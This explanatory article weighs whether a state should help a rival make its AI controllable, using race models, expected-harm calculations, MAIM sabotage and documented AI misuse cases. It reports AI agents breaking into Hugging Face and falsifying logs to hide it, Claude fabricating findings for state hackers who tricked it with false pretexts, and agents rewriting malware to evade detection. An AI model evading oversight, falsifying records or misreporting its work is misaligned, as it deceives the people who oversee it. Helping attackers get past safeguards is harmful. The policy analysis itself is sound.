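# Whether a rival state's controllable AI is preferable to its uncontrollable AI

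## What the question asks and why it arises

Some research on artificial intelligence (AI) aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend and to ensure that people can correct them or switch them off. Governments also treat AI as a source of military and economic power, so a state that leads in this research may face a choice about a rival that is building powerful AI. If the state shares what it knows, the rival's AI becomes more reliable, and a hostile government may gain a powerful system that obeys it. If the state withholds the research, the rival may proceed without solving the problem and may create a powerful system that nobody can control. To choose well, the state needs a view on which outcome it would prefer.

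*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, presents the choice as one for the United States, with China as the rival, as does most writing on the subject. The logic does not depend on which states fill these roles. Chinese officials can ask the same question about American AI, and a government such as Australia's or Brazil's can ask it about both countries' AI.

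### Alignment and control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and training adjusts the system to produce more of what they liked. For example, if a company wants a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, raters mark refusals up and explanations down, and after enough rounds the chatbot mostly refuses. The chatbot is then aligned in this respect, because it behaves as its makers intended.

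A controlled AI does what the government or organisation in charge of it wants, and the people in charge can correct it or shut it down. For example, an air force might plan its missions with an AI system that proposes targets. If an officer deletes half of the targets, the system plans with the rest, and if the officer turns the system off, it stays off.

An uncontrolled AI pursues goals nobody gave it, and its makers cannot reliably correct or stop it. Only small cases have occurred so far. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes one in which nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. The worry is about a much larger case, a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work) that nobody could bring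 back under control.

An AI can be aligned with bad goals. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters prefer, and RAND points out that it can instil freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology equally well. If a censor wants a chatbot that never mentions a massacre and gets one, that chatbot is well aligned. In everyday use, "aligned AI" often suggests "aligned with humanity", which causes a good deal of confusion here. Researchers call whomever or whatever the system follows its alignment target, which may be a person, an institution or a set of values. In the LessWrong forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with "Democracy", "Confucianism" or the American Constitution. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work; CCP and USG are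 the Chinese Communist Party and the US government.) Much of the debate assumes that a state's aligned AI would follow that state's government, a substantial assumption on which the answer partly depends.

### The case for withholding and the case for helping

Those who favour withholding alignment research from a hostile government argue that such a government cannot trust a capable but unreliable AI with anything important, since the system might misread an order or turn on its own operators. On their view, sharing the research would make the AI obedient, and the government will then use it for its own ends, against its neighbours and its own people.

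RAND cites a version of this danger as one reason for caution, since even joint work on safety could give China capabilities that it might one day use against the United States and its allies. American officials hold a broader form of the premise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American AI companies to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that President Trump does not want to share that lead with China. Neither man was talking specifically about alignment research, so their remarks don't show that they accept the whole argument. In Tomás B.'s reading, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner hold a related premise, taking it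 as an axiom that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one.

The case for helping a rival control its AI is that an uncontrolled AI would not serve any state. Other states can threaten a rival government, bargain with it or wait for it to change. It is hard to see how they could do any of this with a system that pursues goals nobody gave it and plans better than they do. Such a system would have no reason to spare the state that withheld help, or to stay within the country that built it. On this view, withholding help reduces the danger from a rival state but creates a greater danger to everyone, including the withholding state's own citizens.

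Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described the fear behind this question in an essay of 22 November 2026. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted the essay and called for a ban on superintelligence. Sharing Wang's fear doesn't commit a person to helping Beijing control its AI, and Ansari's ban would make that choice unnecessary. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) addresses the decision more directly. It observes that many experts want cooperation on safety because the risks are global, while others see a threat to national security, and it argues that the risks and benefits of cooperation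 depend on the specific area.

An AI controlled by a hostile rival could be a calamity, and so could an uncontrolled one. A reader may well accept both arguments and still not know what the state should do.

### Three separate questions

One reason for the difficulty is that people run three questions together.

Asking which outcome is worse means comparing two states of the world, and the comparison is easy to bias by choosing uneven examples. Controllable AI looks preferable if a moderately unpleasant government with a useful AI is compared with human extinction, but it looks worse if a government that conquers the world is compared with a chatbot that malfunctions. A fair comparison assumes equally capable systems, so that the only difference is whether the AI obeys the rival's government or nobody.

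Sharing research changes the chances of each outcome, and it may also change what the rival decides to build and when. The choice therefore depends partly on which policy makes the worse outcome more likely. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI is far worse can still refuse to share, because they expect a rival that trusts its AI more to put it to riskier uses. Someone who most fears the rival's controlled AI might still share a test that exposes unsafe systems, hoping the rival will see the results and hold back. The real options also tend to be narrower than the slogans suggest. A commenter on Tomás B.'s post argued that people very rarely choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China, and more often choose whether a Chinese AGI follows an American one by six to twelve months or by three to six.

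Another commenter there argued that we should ask whether a nation's laboratories seem likely to produce an aligned superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with one. The commenter thought Chinese laboratories had given alignment little attention. Someone replied, citing a 2024 report by Concordia AI as evidence that China does have a debate about AI safety, which sometimes extends to the risk of extinction, though it is less prominent than the American one. These forum comments are mostly impressions and are weak evidence about China. The order of the questions is still right, because what a government intends to do with an AI matters only if it can control the AI.

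Which AI is worse may depend on who is affected. At least four groups have a stake, including the state making the comparison and the rival's own citizens. That state fears a rival's controlled AI because the rival may use it against that state. The rival's citizens would live under the system, and outsiders disagree sharply about what that would be like. In one discussion, a participant expected the Chinese government to share the wealth from AGI more equally than the American one would. Another responded by citing the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, and Xi Jinping's stated opposition to "welfarism".

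People in third countries have a different view. Tomás B., a citizen of neither power, asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system and did not find it obvious which side to support. People in third countries can also be harmed by failures they had no part in. VOA notes that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Future people care most about whether a bad outcome can be undone. One commenter argued that elections would give the United States a few chances to change direction before its long-term course was fixed, and that China might get none, but this is a guess about two political systems under conditions neither has faced.

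The answer to "worse for whom" matters much more when assessing a rival government's obedient AI than when assessing human extinction. Extinction would harm all these groups alike, but the obedient AI would affect them very unequally, and some people, including the rival's leaders and their supporters, would gain from it. A state that counts only its own losses may therefore rank the outcomes differently from one that counts everyone's.

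### The same question from Beijing

From Beijing's perspective, the powerful and possibly hostile government is the American one, which claims the lead in AI and works to preserve it. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. A Chinese planner could reasonably expect the US to use a controlled superintelligence to pursue the same policy with far greater force. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought American talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AI sounded something like a call for global domination.

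The planner has equal reason to fear an uncontrolled American AI, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an American company's models. If Chinese researchers found a method that would have prevented the break-in, Beijing would face the same choice that RAND describes for Washington. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Read literally, this is a preference for American as well as Chinese AI to be controlled. But such statements are easy to make at a summit, and this one leaves open which humans would be in control and what they would order.

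### The US-China talks of 2026

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI for the first time within their economic and trade consultations, according to 第一财经's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's report of a Commerce Ministry briefing. Economic officials meeting on 20 September considered a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington days later produced two agreements: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council of an "AI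 Dialogue" with the next one "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the narrower term researchers use.

Neither announcement defined an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there were two kinds: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. This is close to the distinction between an uncontrolled AI and a controlled one in hostile hands, but the victim may be unable to tell the two apart. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites an article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A channel between the governments might help, but Paul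 Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to sharing alignment research, but it falls well short, because a test can reveal that a model is unsafe without showing how to fix it. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, though VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.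 Even if both armies honour it, the understanding deals only with whether humans control the AI, and an AI that waits for an officer's order is still as dangerous to the other side as the order it receives.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the officials' dialogue, which was announced in September and planned for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), dates that round to the 27th and describes preparatory contacts about its agenda, participants and topics. It is unconfirmed whether the officials met that day or what they discussed if they did.

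## Comparing the two outcomes as expected harm

Four quantities decide how much a rival's AI threatens a state. R is the harm to the state if the rival deploys an AI that the rival's government controls. D is the harm if the rival deploys an AI that nobody controls. The chance that the rival deploys its AI at all is q, and the chance that a deployed AI is a controlled one is p. Together they give:

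expected harm = q × [p × R + (1 − p) × D]

For a planner in Beijing, R and D are harms to China from an American AI. A planner in Brasília needs to apply the formula twice, once for the United States and once for China.

R and D must be measured against the same baseline, which here is a world where the rival deploys nothing and the harm is zero. Someone can easily break this rule without noticing, for example by comparing a rival's controlled AI with a future in which their own country leads the world, but comparing an uncontrolled AI with the present day. This counts the loss of that leadership in R but not in D.

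### A worked example

Suppose D is 100, R is 40, and p and q are both 0.5. A deployed AI then does 70 units of harm on average, and since the chance of deployment is 0.5, the expected harm is 35. If the state shares alignment research and p rises to 0.8, the average harm from a deployed AI drops to 52, and the expected harm drops to 26 if q stays at 0.5.

The value of q may rise, since a government may be more willing to deploy an AI that it trusts. Sharing no longer reduces expected harm once q passes about 0.67, because 0.67 × 52 is roughly the original 35.

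These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the four quantities. The table keeps D at 100 and varies R to show how much depends on R.

| R | Harm without help (p = 0.5, q = 0.5) | Harm with help (p = 0.8, q = 0.5) | Help raises harm if q ends up above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.5 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 35 | 26 | 0.67 |
| 70 | 42.5 | 38 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 55 | 58 | 0.47 |

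While q is fixed, the effect of help depends on whether R is larger or smaller than D. If R is smaller, help lowers expected harm by replacing a worse outcome with a better one. If R is 120, the same help raises expected harm from 55 to 58, because it replaces disasters with an outcome the state considers even worse.

R might be 10 for a distant country that the rival has little reason to coerce. Such a country gains from the help even if the help makes deployment nearly certain. The rival's main adversary, with an R of 70, would stop gaining once q reached 0.56. The two governments could therefore agree on p and q and still disagree about whether anyone should share the research.

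Only the ratio of R to D matters for this decision. Someone who sets D at 10,000 to reflect human extinction, and leaves R at 40, will conclude that the help is worth giving even if deployment becomes certain. The formula also simplifies by holding R constant as p changes, since an AI that obeys more reliably may be more useful to the government commanding it.

A state can also attach conditions to its help. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition over risky technology, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such pacts can sometimes reduce the risks without an outside enforcer. If such a pact raised p to 0.8 and cut q to 0.4, expected harm would fall from 55 to about 46 even for the state with an R of 120. A government that fears its rival's success more than a disaster could therefore still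 have a reason to share.

### Enmity and the race to build AI first

The formula treats p as fixed, but the rivals partly choose it, because careful work takes time and each of them wants to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI. The winner's s corresponds to p, because its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

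A team gets a utility of 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster, and 1 − e from another team's success. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's success is as a fraction of how bad a disaster is. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the example of e = 0.4, at which another firm's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

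Enmity is similar to R/D, but it measures both harms relative to the team's own success. Suppose a state values its own success at 50 units above a world where the rival deploys nothing. An R of 40 then becomes a loss of 90 and a D of 100 becomes a loss of 150, so enmity is 0.6, while R/D is 0.4. The change of baseline affects the ratio but not which outcome is worse, since enmity exceeds 1 exactly when R exceeds D.

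How much safety will a team choose? The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Say all the teams have settled on the same s, and one of them trims its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the team's own success is worth 1 and a rival's is worth 1 − e, and each comes about with probability s. The gain from trimming is therefore ε × se/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in a race that the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε times its chance of winning, 1/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then

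1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. A large μ means that capability decides the race and skimping gains little.

With two teams and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 0.75 at e = 1, 0.5 at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.25. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes from hostility. Knowing capabilities also raises the risk. At e = 0.5, it is about 0.78 if each team knows only its own capability and about 0.67 if every team knows everyone's, compared with 0.5 if no team knows any.

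Help that makes safety easier to achieve amounts to a higher μ, and at e = 1, doubling μ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the risk from 0.75 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. A state that shares alignment research may therefore lower the risk by reducing enmity, even if the research is only modestly useful.

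Sharing the prize has a similar effect. Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the model, under which the winner gives part of its gains to good causes. If the winner pledges half, and the competitors regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625. With two teams, no information and a μ of 0.5, that would lower the risk from 0.75 to 0.6. The proposal is for firms, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become strong enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. States would have no court to go to, so a pledge between Washington and Beijing would be harder to believe.

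In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner, so the figures above are probably near the pessimistic end. Hostility may also affect q. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial competitor does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

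Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity (e) could exceed 1 among teams that would rather have a disaster than see the other win. This is the hawkish ranking, with R above D, and they leave it out of scope. The calculated risk does not jump as enmity passes 1 (at e = 1.2, the two teams with no information face a risk of about 0.79), but a team's interest in its rival's safety reverses. When a rival wins, the team's payoff is (1 − e) multiplied by the rival's safety level. Below an enmity of 1, this payoff grows as the rival becomes safer, so a team would share a safety technique if doing so didn't hurt its chances in the race. Above 1, the payoff shrinks as the rival becomes safer, so the team would prefer its rival to be careless.

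### The hawkish ranking in later models

Sharing alignment research is hardest to justify when a state prefers disaster to its rival's success. The later models do not cover this case.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe costs both states C, which has no upper limit. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and their uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Depending on these values, the states end up in one of four "strategic worlds":

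- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, even if they know that the race will probably end badly.
- In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the values of C that separate the different outcomes. With two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) and the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above about 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If uncertainty doubles, these borders drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that doubts anyone can build the technology has less reason to take risks to be first. Subversion becomes possible when one state is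 ahead. If the leader's chance of winning is about 88%, a C of 2 is enough to make it pause, but the laggard still races.

A C above 1 is less of a departure from the 2013 model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. On the older scale, enmity equals W/(1 + C), so a winner-takes-all race with a C of 9 is a race with an enmity of 0.1. The new worlds probably come more from the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing than from the higher C. The hawkish ranking is impossible here because it would require an enmity above 1, and W cannot exceed 1 while the cost C cannot be negative.

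The paper then argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, and that this fear would move the world towards a pause. It cites open letters, opinion polls (those it describes are mostly American) and government action such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence shows little about how Beijing rates the danger. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

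*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes a model with an enmity of exactly 1. The report proposes a tamper-resistant processor on AI chips that would let states prove to one another what the chips have and have not done. An appendix models whether two states would keep to an agreement verified this way. Each state receives 1 for cooperating, a higher payoff, such as 1.5, for winning a race, and 0 for either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. If a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if doing so gives it at least a 74% chance of winning.

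Aarne and Petrie say that equating the two losses is probably unrealistic, because states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. They add that a more realistic value would make breaking the agreement more tempting in some cases. For instance, if defeat is worth 0.3, the 74% threshold falls to about 68%, because a failed gamble would be less bad.

If a state instead considers defeat worse than catastrophe and values it at −0.3, the threshold rises to about 78%. The hawkish state is then the more reliable partner, because it fears losing a race more than its partner does and the agreement protects it from having to run one. This holds only while the agreement keeps the two sides level and inspectors catch cheating quickly. Extreme fear of a rival makes a state unwilling to share alignment research, but under these conditions it could make the same state willing to accept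 strict mutual limits.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I and wins a prize V if the AI is aligned, which happens with probability π. If the AI is misaligned, both states lose D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
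- coming second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them, and the choice depends only on whether πV exceeds I. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, each state prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment breaks even only at 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper one moves to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

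Whether D cancels depends on which options the state compares. If the only choice is between deploying first and coming second, someone deploys either way, so the shared danger doesn't affect the comparison. If both states could hold back, neither would suffer D, and D would count again, as it does for Roussel and colleagues and for Aarne and Petrie. Tan justifies the narrower choice by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. That may be true in the final weeks of a race, but it poorly describes the years beforehand, when states decide about sharing research.

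Tan also makes a stronger claim in prose than in the algebra. Tan writes of "the certain doom of the follower", but in the model a state whose rival succeeds safely receives zero or a small share of the prize. Either is always better than losing D, so the hawkish ranking is again absent.

The model can also include the harm, R, that a rival's safe success does to the state that comes second. D still cancels, but the minimum prize that makes a state want to deploy first falls by R. If R is 40, the threshold in the example falls from 20 to -20, so each state would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop the other.

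The size of the catastrophe, D, does matter in Tan's model if a state believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. The state then has an extra reason to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D is 100, a state that gives itself a 60% chance of success and its rival 40% has a premium of 20. Helping the rival reach 60% would remove the premium and so remove one reason to rush. If a rival's safe success also does harm R, improving the rival's safety changes the pressure to go first in proportion to R − D. Help therefore slows the race when R is less than D and speeds it up when R is greater.

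The table sets out how each model values the outcomes.

| Model | Rival's safe success | Disaster | Possible enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 − e | 0 | 0 to 1; above 1 mentioned but left out |
| Bova and colleagues | 1 − e | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 − W | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Aarne and Petrie | 0 | 0 | exactly 1 |
| Tan | zero or a share of the prize | −D | below 1 |

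None of these papers shows that R is smaller than D. They either assume the ranking or go no further than finding the point where the two are equal. Their models therefore contain no argument against the belief that a rival's rule would be worse than extinction.

But a state can accept a large risk of disaster without preferring disaster to defeat. Suppose it can either let its rival win or rush out its own AI, which will fail catastrophically with probability f. Rushing is worth 1 − f and conceding is worth 1 − e, where e is the state's enmity toward its rival, so the state rushes whenever f is smaller than e. A government with an enmity of 0.4 would take a 39% chance of catastrophe over certain defeat.

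In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn of reasoning like this. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, but much less enmity is enough to make officials accept such a risk. They contrast such officials with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

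### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (the Alexandr Wang whose 2026 essay on superintelligence appears in the previous section) argue that a state's very powerful AI puts other states' survival at risk whether the state keeps or loses control of it. They claim that both outcomes are bad enough for a government to act, but do not try to settle which is worse for a rival state. They call the killing of all humans the worst foreseeable result of an American superintelligence project, though, so they do not regard the two outcomes as equally bad.

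Suppose R and D are both 100. The expected harm is then 100 × q, whatever the value of p. Sharing or withholding alignment research therefore makes no difference, and the only thing worth changing is q, the chance that the rival deploys. Hendrycks and colleagues reach the corresponding conclusion that states will sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state makes a bid for superintelligence, because each knows that the others would disable it before it succeeded.

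They expect sabotage to escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage to learn what to target. It might then use insiders or hackers to tamper quietly with a project's training data or models, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Next, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres or threaten unrelated targets. Defence would be difficult because building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders could still betray it.

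*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already the default but must be maintained. It recommends that states tell each other which acts would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Critics mainly reply that the nuclear comparison fails because an AI project's approach to dominance lacks the unmistakable signs of a nuclear attack. Satellites can find a giant data centre, but they cannot show how capable its model is or whether a new training method has just made it much more capable. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on suspicion may start a war over a project that posed no threat. Tan also points out that, unlike in the nuclear case, a state that has lost the race has no credible way to strike back. Sabotage must therefore happen before the race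 ends, when the evidence is weakest.

Hendrycks and colleagues open themselves to this objection with their own argument against a voluntary moratorium. They reject one partly because nobody could verify it, so each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. But a state that cannot tell whether its rival has paused will also struggle to tell when its rival has crossed the line that calls for sabotage. They propose greater transparency to solve this, but a pause would need much the same transparency. MAIM does have one advantage over a bare promise, which is that a state caught cheating would lose its project to force.

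Sabotage could also make the rival's AI more dangerous. Damaging a power plant delays a project and lowers q, but secretly tampering with training data may leave the rival with an AI that is less reliable than the rival believes, which lowers p. If D is 100 and R is 40, a campaign that cut q from 0.5 to 0.4 but also cut p from 0.5 to 0.2 would leave the expected harm roughly unchanged at about 35.

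## What a government could do with an AI that obeys it

The examples so far used values from 10 to 120 for R, the harm from a rival's controlled AI, and the case for helping the rival depended heavily on which value was right. To estimate R, we need to consider what a government could do with an obedient AI, both to other countries and to its own people. Governments already do some of these things with today's weaker systems. The outcome people fear most is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals and keep them subdued, and no government has come near it. A government might fail to control an AI that powerful, but R covers only the case where it succeeds.

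### Cyber operations

The best-documented cases involve espionage. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

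The hackers chose a target, and their software split the attack into small technical jobs for copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in at a few points, mainly to approve a break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. An operator who spends ten minutes on a four-hour job could in principle run 24 jobs at once.

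In practice the operators had more to do, because they had to check Claude's claims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were public knowledge. It gave the group a great deal of cheap labour but few new kinds of attack, since the group relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools.

The hackers had to trick Claude by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and Anthropic banned their accounts once it understood what they were doing. A government that controls its own AI would face neither problem. If alignment research also made the system's reports more honest, the government would need fewer people to check them. An equally capable but obedient AI could therefore probably do more than Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

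Newer cases show the same division of labour. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the people behind them often supervised the work rather than doing it themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links one group to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had recognised its malware. When one had, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it. Defenders used to slow attackers by forcing them to build new tools, but this group had automated that work. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

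Anthropic found that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread beyond governments to criminals and lone hackers. It also traced attacks on about fifty organisations to two people it described as undergraduates in Hunan, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). This reduces R somewhat, because R counts only the harm that the rival's AI adds, and a ministry that already faces constant AI-run attacks from criminals loses less when another government also attacks it.

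Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, which sees only how its own models are used and sells those models for cyber defence. As an American company, it also has little reason to publish what American agencies do with AI, so a planner in Beijing could not reasonably take the lack of American cases as a sign of American restraint.

### Weapons and pressure on weaker states

Anthropic's 2026 report also covers people who used Claude to write software for conventional weapons, and The Next Web counts three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for its missiles, one of which had a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. An AI can evidently do some of an engineer's work for a group that has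 few engineers, but the group still needs the rest of the rocket to work.

A much better AI could design weapons, plan campaigns and organise supplies faster than any general staff. Turning those plans into an army would be harder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robots are not yet good enough to produce them very quickly. The rival would have to build factories first, and other states could see them going up and respond.

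A government needs far less power to coerce one weak country than to overpower every country at once. It could threaten to shut down a port or a power grid, or to publish a minister's stolen messages. It could also have an AI trace every payment that breaks its sanctions. To Brazil, the United States looks at least as likely as China to do this. A country with no advanced AI and no nuclear weapons could do little in return. A neighbour in a border dispute with the rival should use a much higher R than the distant country in the earlier example.

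### Surveillance and policing at home

Mali shows how little a government now needs to watch a whole country. The Next Web describes a surveillance platform called Lakana 360, which a single Claude subscriber built with the AI doing the work of an engineering team. Anthropic believes he is a consultant who works with Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitored about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile operators and bypassed a rule requiring a court order before an operator could release certain records. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the platform, which ran on other AI models on its owners' computers.

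A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious affairs has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In another Chinese case, Claude scored social media posts by political sensitivity and flagged people for what the operators called "control".

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. That may be true so far, but the high cost of surveillance has protected less prominent critics. A government that can afford to investigate only the most prominent ones may investigate the rest once an investigation costs almost nothing.

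*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether facial-recognition AI keeps a government in power, using Chinese procurement contracts and records of local unrest since the early 2010s. It found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is better evidence than a list of misuse cases because it measures an effect. But it concerns protests in a state that was already stable, so it tells us less about whether AI could save a government in serious trouble.

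All of these systems still depend on people. An AI can identify a protester, but a police officer has to make the arrest, and officers sometimes refuse. In August 1991 members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Even brutal rulers have needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and have had to keep most of them paid, frightened or convinced.

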